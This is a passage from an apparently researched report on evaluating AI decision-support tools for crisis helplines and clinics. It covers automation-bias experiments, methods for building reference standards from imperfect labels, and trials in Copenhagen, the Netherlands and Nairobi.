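*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment closest to issue tagging. The researchers recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly using a list of 20 themes about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

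Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When they saw GPT-4's labels, it included 81 to 87%. When the researchers scored the models against the second set of labels instead of the first, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model's output had changed. Suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

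The participants were not experts, and experts might be less influenced by what they see. But an open review of a helpline's tags also involves many loosely defined labels that could plausibly apply, and nothing suggests that responders would be unaffected.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. A review form that lets people accept a tag with one click but requires a comment to reject it will therefore produce more agreement.

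### Mental-health and crisis staff

No published experiment seems to have given working crisis responders deliberately wrong suggestions, though two come close. Even the review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* illustrates automation bias with a trial of physicians.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) used the basic design with 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 written cases in random order. Five cases came without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. A choice scored 1 if a panel of specialists considered it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. The average score was 0.36 without a recommendation, 0.38 with a good one and 0.30 with a bad one.

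Bad recommendations made clinicians' judgements worse, but far less than in the mammography study, and good ones made no clear difference. Perhaps the clinicians had less reason to trust the tool. The researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, while the radiologists in the mammography study first saw ten correct suggestions from the same model.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without AI advice, neither affected the decisions. When a biased model recommended what to do, clinicians' odds of calling the police were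 about 50% higher for African-American men than for white men, and for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The other participants shifted at least as much. Because race and religion were assigned at random, the model's recommendations can't have reflected a real difference in danger.

The best evidence on actual crisis staff is observational. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an Indian helpline where counsellors can ask an AI "copilot" to draft a reply. Of 94,209 messages from counsellors using it, 27,778 (29%) were drafts that they had substantially edited, most often by removing a question. In a survey of 56 counsellors, 98% found the copilot helpful. But 20% said it helped most in suicide and self-harm cases, while 14% said it helped least in those cases. Because the study didn't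 plant errors in the drafts, it can't show how many of the lightly edited ones were good and how many the counsellors should have changed.

### Was the reviewer swayed or corrected?

Reviewers sometimes adopt the tool's answer because they defer to it, and sometimes because it shows them something real that they had overlooked. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they had changed their ratings because the AI output drew their attention to a finding they had missed, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than themselves. One of Pham and colleagues' counsellors said the copilot had flagged the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case.

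The labelling experiment fits both readings. GPT-4's and Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 when scored against each other, about what one would expect if each were right roughly 79% of the time and their mistakes were independent (0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62). So both sets of suggestions could have led the workers towards the same, better labels. One could check this by scoring Llama's labels against those of the workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. If Llama's score rose to about 0.79, the workers had probably found better labels. If it rose no higher than about 0.62, Llama's score against GPT-4 itself, they had probably just followed GPT-4.

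Wrong suggestions are a more direct way to distinguish the two explanations, because a reviewer who adopts a wrong suggestion can't have learned the right answer from it. But agreement with a wrong suggestion isn't always deference either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some people would have made the same mistake without the AI.

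*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to every conversation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

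| | Doctor agreed when the AI was hidden | Doctor agreed when it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

The 40% is shared error. The AI received only the information the doctor asked about, so if the doctor missed an important question, both could easily reach the same wrong diagnosis. Only the remaining 17 points can come from seeing the suggestion, and with so few consultations the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 37 points.

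Seeing a correct suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount, 18 points, even though doctors were more likely to agree anyway when the AI was right. When the doctor would otherwise have disagreed, seeing the suggestion changed the diagnosis in about half of consultations if it was right and just over a quarter if it was wrong. The doctors were therefore partly judging the suggestions and partly going along with them. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the tool, but the experts who judged the diagnoses didn't know which suggestions the doctors had seen.

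### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience usually helps reviewers resist wrong AI output, though it didn't protect the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

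Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast with a tool that highlights signs of autism in clinical notes. When the tool was wrong, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that trainees made only four such decisions and trained clinicians only six.

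Knowing about AI is a weaker safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, had taken a course on it. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning had learned to ignore the tool rather than to recognise when it was wrong. They followed only 5% of recommendations, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, yet made worse choices overall.

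Studies conflict on whether explanations help. Jacobs and colleagues found the lowest scores when a bad recommendation came with a list of the patient characteristics behind it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several kinds of explanation in radiology cases and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians catch the model's errors. An explanation probably helps when the reader can check it against the case.

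Citations may make a tool's wrong answers more persuasive. When the tool was wrong in Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no citation supported the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The citations may not have caused this difference, because physicians who already found the tool's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

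*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of warnings with 72 physicians, in which half of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light rating each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw neither. But three other language models supplied the ratings, so the traffic light was a second opinion as much as a warning, and it would miss mistakes that all the models share.

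In Schroeder and colleagues' study, labelling suggestions as coming from AI made little difference, and workers adopted most of them with or without the label. Wording had more effect in the hotline experiment, where the biased model influenced decisions when it recommended an action but not when it only flagged a risk of violence.

### Four ways to run a review

| Design | What it can measure | Main weakness | Cost |
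|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Agreement with independent judgements | Reviewers may miss something that the tool found | A full judgement of every case |
| Open | Whether reviewers find the output acceptable | Can't separate quality from influence | Often the least work |
| Judge first, then see | How often the tool changes minds, and in which direction | Reviewers may defend their first answer | Two judgements per case |
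| Two unlabelled answers | Which answer reviewers prefer | The preferred answer may be wrong | Both answers must look alike |

Open review may save less time than it seems to. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly. The researchers therefore chose open review for the rest of their data, but the evidence for that choice is weak because there were only two annotators and both had already done an open round. Schroeder and colleagues' workers took longer with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

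When reviewers judge a case before seeing the tool's output, they give a blind answer that can be used to score the tool, and they still have a chance to notice a mistake once they see the output. However, they may not want to contradict themselves, which is a form of *anchoring*, the pull of whichever answer comes first. The rate at which they switch to the tool's answer can therefore understate how often the tool was right.

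Hiding who wrote each answer prevents reviewers' prejudice about the source from affecting their ratings. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of clinical notes less favourably when they believed that AI had written them, whether or not the summaries were correct. However, DHInsights describes an MIT study in which members of the public, who weren't told the source, preferred AI answers to doctors' answers even when the AI was wrong. Reviewers can prefer an answer because it is fluently written, so they need to judge correctness separately and be able to reject both answers. If they are comparing lists of issue tags, they could also tell that the longer list is the tool's.

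A helpline could combine these designs. Reviewers would first tag each conversation without seeing any existing tags, then decide whether one extra tag they hadn't chosen also applies. The extra tag would come from the tool, the original responder or the researchers, who would plant a wrong one, and reviewers wouldn't know which. Suppose they accepted 60% of the tool's tags, 50% of the responders' and 30% of the planted ones. The 30% would measure how readily reviewers accept tags that don't fit, and knowing the source couldn't explain the 10-point gap between the tool and the responders. The planted tags would have to be plausible, because reviewers would reject absurd ones and appear more careful than they are. Someone would also have to confirm that the planted tags are wrong, which is difficult when a tag such as "isolated" could apply to so many conversations.

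## Building a better reference standard from imperfect labels

Planting wrong tags and calculating accuracy scores both require someone to know the right answers. When neither the original label nor one expert's opinion is good enough, researchers can combine several imperfect answers into a reference standard. They can take a vote, have experts talk until they agree, wait for a later outcome, combine several tests by a fixed rule, or use a statistical model to estimate how often each rater is wrong. All of these methods rely on assumptions about how mistakes arise, and crisis-line labels often violate those assumptions.

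### From voting to discussion

A majority vote works well when raters make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not, but badly when the deciding evidence is easy to overlook, because one careful rater loses to two who missed it.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured this problem in the grading of diabetic damage to the retina. Three retinal specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. According to the consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%. Discussion raised 97 grades and lowered 16.

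Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus in 193 cases. The most common cause, in 69 of these, was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 were disagreements over whether a mark was real damage or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A grader who alone spots a microaneurysm would lose a majority vote, but in a discussion could show it to the other two.

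The new standard also made improvements in the AI model easier to see. For moderate or worse disease, an older version had an AUC of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the final version scored 0.986 against both. Neither version scored higher against the consensus, but the gain between versions was larger. The two standards differed more when the team included mild disease. Giving the model sharper images raised its AUC by only about 0.01 against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. Sharper images probably helped the model find microaneurysms, some of which would have counted as false alarms under the majority vote.

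Krause and colleagues also credit the consensus grades with improving the model itself. They chose the model's settings using consensus grades for only 3,737 photographs, about 0.2% of the number in the training set. But they also changed the image size, the type of network and the amount of training data, so the study can't show how much the consensus grades contributed.

The consensus can also be wrong. The three specialists didn't discuss photographs they already agreed on, so they had no chance to catch a sign there that all of them had missed. They settled some disputes by defining the boundaries between grades more precisely, and another panel might have drawn those boundaries elsewhere. In any discussion, a senior or confident member can also persuade the others even when wrong. Recording each member's independent answers first at least lets readers see how much the discussion changed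 them.

### Combined tests and later outcomes

When a condition has several mediocre tests but no good one, researchers can combine the results using a rule such as "infected if at least two tests are positive". The FDA accepts a standard that an expert panel constructs this way, provided the panel works independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects samples.

Studies don't always keep the reference standard independent of the test being evaluated. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, lists a 2014 study that compared four tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two were positive. Each test therefore helped decide the results it was scored against. The same thing could happen less visibly at a helpline. If its standard counts a conversation as high risk when a supervisor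 called the texter back, and supervisors call back whenever the tool raises a flag, the tool's flags would help determine the labels used to score it.

A later outcome, such as a hospital admission, doesn't depend on how anyone read a transcript. It works as a reference standard for conditions that soon become apparent and that treatment doesn't change in the meantime. Suicide risk meets neither requirement, since most people at risk survive and a good response may be why.

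### Estimating each rater's error rate

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to weight raters by their reliability without knowing any of the right answers. The method infers reliability from the pattern of agreement. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true status of each case.
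2. Treating that guess as correct, estimate the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is a true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose responders A, B and C each read the same 1,000 conversations and say whether the texter is at risk. The counts are invented.

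| Answers | Conversations | Majority vote | Probability of risk after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 65 | Yes | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| A yes, B and C split | 90 | Yes | 90% | 97% |
| A yes, B and C no | 42 | No | 24% | 70% |
| A no, B and C yes | 15 | Yes | 56% | 48% |
| A no, B and C split | 150 | No | 4% | 6% |
| All no | 638 | No | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The majority says yes in 170 conversations, so the first estimate of the base rate is 17%. A said yes in 155 of those 170, for a sensitivity of 91.2%, while B and C each said yes in 125, or 73.5%. Among the other 830 conversations, A said yes in 5.1%, and B and C in 9.0% each. For the 42 conversations that only A flagged, step 3 compares two products:

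at risk: 0.17 × 0.912 × 0.265 × 0.265 ≈ 0.011

not at risk: 0.83 × 0.051 × 0.910 × 0.910 ≈ 0.035

The probability of risk is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.035), or about 24%. The majority vote had treated these conversations as safe. Counting them as partly risky raises the estimate of A's reliability and lowers those of B and C, which raises the probability again in the next round. The estimates settle at a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% for A, and at 60% and 90% for both B and C. The invented counts came from responders with these error rates, so the method is right in this case. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels every conversation the same way A does.

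### When raters share errors

Multiplying the three responders' rates together is correct only if, among conversations with the same true status, one responder's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Statisticians call such methods *latent-class models* because nobody observes the true class. The equations in *Multiple diagnostic tests* multiply the rates of three medical tests in the same way.

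Now suppose B and C have the same error rates as before but always make the same mistakes, perhaps because one trainer taught them both a faulty rule. They agree in every conversation, so the method estimates that both are perfect. It estimates that A, still the best of the three, has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 89%.

Having the same people label more conversations wouldn't help. Three yes-or-no raters can produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each rater. It can therefore often fit the data perfectly even when its main assumption is false, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true.

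This is a serious risk at a helpline, where responders have usually had the same training. Adding the tool as a fourth rater would increase the risk. If the tool was trained on the responders' tags, it would reproduce their misconceptions, and the method would count that agreement as evidence of reliability.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call independent errors "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". Newer latent-class models allow some raters to share errors, but the analyst has to specify how. The FDA warns that models that fit the same data equally well can give very different sensitivities, and recommends reporting results from several. For crisis-line tags, recruiting raters from different organisations would also help, because they are less likely to share a misconception.

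### Rechecking only the disagreements

One way to reduce expert review is to accept the answer wherever the tool and the original label agree and ask an expert to settle the rest. Laboratories have long done this when testing for infections, and call it *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. However, it biases the results in the tool's favour.

To see the bias in an extreme case, suppose the tool, the original label and the recheck are all worthless, and each comes out positive at random in 10% of 1,000 cases. The tool and the label are both positive in 10 cases and both negative in 810. They disagree in the other 180, with only the tool positive in 90 and only the label positive in 90. The recheck is positive in 9 cases from each group of 90, and the researchers replace the original label with the recheck result.

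| | Original labels | After rechecking disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 100 | 28 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 10 | 19 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 10% | 68% |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 82% | 91% |

The tool's flags are still random. Its sensitivity rises because the recheck removes 81 of the 90 positives that the tool missed but does not check the 10 positives on which the tool and label agreed by chance. If the researchers rechecked all 1,000 cases, the tool would again have found about 10 of 100 positives. As the FDA points out, even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because rechecking only the disagreements can turn some of them into agreements but cannot turn an agreement into a disagreement.

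### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The practice became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The older method, growing the bacterium in a culture, missed many infections, so a new test that found them would seem to raise false alarms. The same happens when a crisis tool flags a risk that the responder overlooked. Laboratories therefore ran a third test on samples that were positive only on the new test, and counted the patient as infected if the third test was also positive.

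Alula Hadgu, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) replied in the same journal with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. A later defence, *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), argued that comparing a new test with culture alone is also biased. It found that the bias in specificity under discrepant analysis was small and generally smaller than with culture alone, while the bias in sensitivity depended on how often culture gave false positives.

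Hadgu (2001) rejected this defence in *Discrepant analysis*, using a published example to show that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by a clinically important amount. Hadgu's more basic objection was that a new test should never be used to help determine who has the disease. Discrepant analysis does use it this way, because the new test's result determines which patients are checked again.

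The defenders were right that the unrevised figure can be further from the truth than the revised one. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither is always closer, and two invented examples, one from the FDA and one from their paper, show this. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Example | Sensitivity against original labels | After rechecking disagreements | Sensitivity with a perfect standard |
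|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 90% | 99% | 96% |

Rechecking moves the estimate away from the truth in the first example and towards it in the second. A team that has rechecked only the disagreements can't tell which situation it is in. The revision can raise the tool's measured accuracy but can't lower it, which is a good reason not to publish the revised figure as an accuracy estimate.

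In the FDA's example, a perfect recheck of the nine disagreements finds eight in favor of the new test, so the new test is right more often than the comparator. But both tests also missed the same six true cases, which nobody rechecked because the tests agreed. Similarly, reviewers could be right every time they side with a crisis tool against the original labels, and their reviews still wouldn't show how many texters the tool and the labels had both missed.

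Published studies still handle this differently. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports that, after rechecking, a test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and its positive predictive value from 71% to 84%. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* reports that a third test agreed with the new one in 34 of 52 disagreements. The third test used the same DNA preparation, so a fault in it could have caused errors in more than one test.

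### Rechecking some of the agreements

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well. It uses the same weighting as the Begg–Greenes correction, with four groups of cases instead of two. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 3,000 cases in which a perfect test checks 200 from each group:

| Tool and label | Cases | True cases among the 200 checked | Estimated true cases in the group |
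|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only tool positive | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Only label positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Both negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The tool flagged an estimated 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 of the 2,040 true cases, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. A simple random sample would have required about 1,450 checks instead of 800 for the same precision.

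Crisis lines would save less because, as with Cerebral's unflagged messages, the group that neither the tool nor the responder flagged would need a very large sample. Teams are also most tempted to skip this group. If the physicians in the German sepsis study had skipped the charts without a billing code, they would have missed most of the severe cases.

The calculation also requires the recheck to be correct. A helpline has no perfect test for suicide risk, so the best it can do is use a blind panel with written criteria, and it should describe the result as agreement with that panel. If the recheckers could see which answer was the tool's, automation bias would return.

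### When experts disagree for good reasons

All these methods assume that each case has one right answer. This is reasonable for a microaneurysm, which is either in the photograph or not, but less so for many judgements about distress. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had experts assign each message to one of six kinds of crisis or to "no crisis". Their examples of violent thoughts include "I imagine hurting people and it scares me", and they acknowledge in their definition that such fears may stem from anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One clinician could reasonably see this message as a sign of danger to others and another could see it as a sign of an anxiety problem, but the scheme allows only one category.

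Suicide risk ratings have the same difficulty. Two clinicians may notice the same facts but disagree about how much weight to give a past attempt, or whether a missed emergency is worse than an unwanted police visit. Discussion can produce a single rating here too, but perhaps only because one clinician gave in.

Some researchers therefore propose keeping the spread of opinions as the reference standard. Suppose three of five reviewers rate a conversation as high risk. A majority vote records "high risk", exactly as if all five had agreed. Now compare a tool that gives a probability of 0.60 with one that gives 0.95, using the squared difference from the reference:

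| Reference | Error of the 0.60 tool | Error of the 0.95 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (1.0) | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Share of reviewers (0.6) | 0 | 0.12 |

Scoring against the majority label rewards the second tool for being more certain than the experts were. Majority labels often hide this kind of disagreement, as the VERA-MH panel's consensus did for about a quarter of its items.

One objection is that a few reviewers give only a rough idea of how much experts disagree. If experts in general are evenly divided about a conversation, a random panel of five will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. This noise does little harm when averaged over many conversations, but it makes the share for any one conversation unreliable.

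Reviewers' ratings can also differ because of carelessness, and a tool shouldn't get credit for reproducing those differences. A helpline could separate careless disagreements from differences in judgment by recording independent ratings, letting reviewers point out evidence that others had missed, and then asking for private ratings again. Disagreements caused by a skipped message should mostly disappear, leaving those about how to weigh the evidence.

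A responder still has to decide what to do, but with a spread of opinions the helpline can set a different threshold for each decision, whereas a majority vote sets every threshold at one half. The helpline might send a conversation to a supervisor if even one reviewer in five would rate the risk as high, and call emergency services only if nearly all of them would.

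## Trials of what happens to staff decisions, patients and callers

A correct output helps only if it changes what someone does. Researchers test this by showing the output to some staff and not to others, then comparing their decisions or what happens to their patients. They have run such trials on a Danish emergency line, at a Dutch suicide-prevention helpline and in Kenyan clinics. Staff behaviour sometimes improved, but none of the trials showed that patients or callers did better.

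### From a correct output to a benefit

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. For the tool to help this child, Njeri had to see its output, believe it and act on it in time, and the action had to help. A correct warning would have added nothing if she had already recognized the problem.

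Few cases get through every step. Suppose 100 callers to a helpline are in real danger and a tool flags 90 of them, but responders would have missed only 14 of those 90 without it. Suppose also that responders see 90% of flags, believe 60% of those they see, and act in time on 80% of those they believe, and that acting helps a third of callers.

| | Callers |
|---|---|
| In danger | 100 |
| Flagged by the tool | 90 |
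| Responder would have missed the danger | 14 |
| Responder sees the flag | 13 |
| Responder believes it | 8 |
| Responder acts in time | 6 |
| The action helps | 2 |

At these invented rates, a tool with 90% sensitivity helps two callers in 100. Its wrong outputs can pass through the same steps and do harm.

Acting on an alert in time depends on staffing as well as attention. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital where a physician assistant follows up sepsis alerts but can monitor only a fixed number of patients per shift. Patients already being treated count toward that limit, so a correct alert may arrive when nobody is free to respond.

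A trial that measures only the final outcome can't show where the benefit was lost. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites a survey of 41 randomised trials in health care, in which 93% of completed assessments included no analysis of the model's errors. The Danish and Kenyan studies are more informative because they logged the tool's output even when staff couldn't see it.

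### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency service has software that monitors calls and recalculates every second the probability that someone's heart has stopped. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest quickly can talk the caller through CPR before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the software's alerts helped. Between September 2018 and December 2019, whenever the software detected a possible arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

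The researchers confirmed arrests in a national registry. The evaluators who reviewed the recordings didn't know which dispatchers had seen an alert. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
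| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the software caught more arrests than dispatchers did. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, it caught 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers caught 77.5%. It had caught 84.1% in tests on past calls, so it performed about as well in live use.

An alert can help only with arrests that the software catches and the dispatcher misses, so the 7.5-point gap doesn't show how much alerts could have raised recognition. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software caught, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, even if dispatchers had followed every one. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 points. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so the trial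 doesn't rule out a useful effect.

Blomberg and colleagues blame dispatchers' failure to comply with the alerts. Without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the first group, and with alerts they still missed 22. The display was conspicuous, so they probably saw most alerts and didn't believe them. They had some reason for doubt, since 82% of the alerts in that group were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the software didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher couldn't easily tell a true alert from a false one.

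Acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but led to 1,519 extra full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. That might be worthwhile, since it would have increased the number of ambulances sent out by only 2.7%. But the trial wasn't designed to measure survival, so it can't show how many lives would have been saved by catching those 54 arrests.

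Two other problems could have hidden a benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls without them. The servers were also too small, and the software missed a quarter of all calls during the trial. The missed calls don't bias the comparison, but in ordinary use those callers would have got no help from the software.

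### Suggested replies at a Dutch helpline

The trial closest to crisis-line work took place at 113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline in the Netherlands. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues gave some counsellors a tool that suggests replies during a chat (*Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*). When a counsellor clicks for help, the tool searches 3,816 past chats that help seekers rated positively, finds the five most similar moments and shows what the counsellor wrote next in each. Copying and pasting is disabled, so counsellors have to put the suggestion in their own words.

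The researchers randomly assigned counsellors to work with or without the tool. After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it (p = 0.36). The counsellors rated themselves and knew whether they had the tool, so this measure was not blinded.

The trial was too small to support firm conclusions. The team wanted 74 counsellors for up to ten shifts each, but got 48 counsellors and 167 completed questionnaires. Of the first 40 people to sign up, 25 never completed a questionnaire.

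The logs are more informative. Two researchers, one of whom had written the software, labelled 180 requests for suggestions.

| | Requests | At least one usable suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 113 (63%) |
| Excluding the start and end of chats | 152 | 103 (68%) |
| Also excluding badly timed requests | 64 | 53 (83%) |

Many of the badly timed requests came after the counsellor had already replied. The 83% applies only to the 64 well-timed requests, about a third of the total. Counsellors used all or part of a suggestion in 36 of those 64 cases. The researchers judged usability in an open review, with the suggestions in front of them, so the 83% may be too high.

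This tool failed mostly at the timing step. Salmi and colleagues suspect that counsellors didn't trust it yet and were testing it against their own replies. They propose either training or having the tool offer a suggestion when a counsellor has been inactive for a while. The second idea seems better, because a counsellor in a difficult chat has little attention left for deciding when to click.

Chats in which counsellors used the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, compared with 52 for other chats. Counsellors may have turned to it in harder conversations, or longer chats may have given them more chances to use it. The trial didn't compare outcomes for help seekers, which was a missed opportunity because the helpline already collects their ratings after chats and had used them to build the tool.

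### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green response means no concerns, a yellow one contains advice that the clinician may choose to read, and a red one opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.

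In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits in the group with the tool and 35% in the group without it, a relative reduction of 16%. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, a relative reduction of 13%.

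The improvement depended on getting clinicians to act on the tool's responses. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last response in any category was still red. In the first month it was 35 to 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the responses. Some clinicians weren't getting responses in time because the system was slow, and others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards.

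Penda therefore fixed problems at the steps of seeing, believing and acting in time. But only clinicians with the tool got this coaching, so the study measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Regular feedback from a manager might have reduced errors even without the tool.

Although the physicians were blinded, they judged care from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, with a median of 600 characters by the end compared with 490. A clinician who had always given good advice but started writing it down would appear to make fewer errors. The physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians had been adjusting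 their notes to satisfy a similar model.

The evidence on patients is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports can also make bad care look good. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

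Reviewers thought that following the tool's red alerts might have prevented two deaths. An infant with low oxygen died during the first month, after the tool had recommended oxygen in red alerts that the clinician may never have seen. A young adult with chest pain died in the group without the tool, where red alerts were logged but not shown on the clinician's screen.

### The later randomised trial

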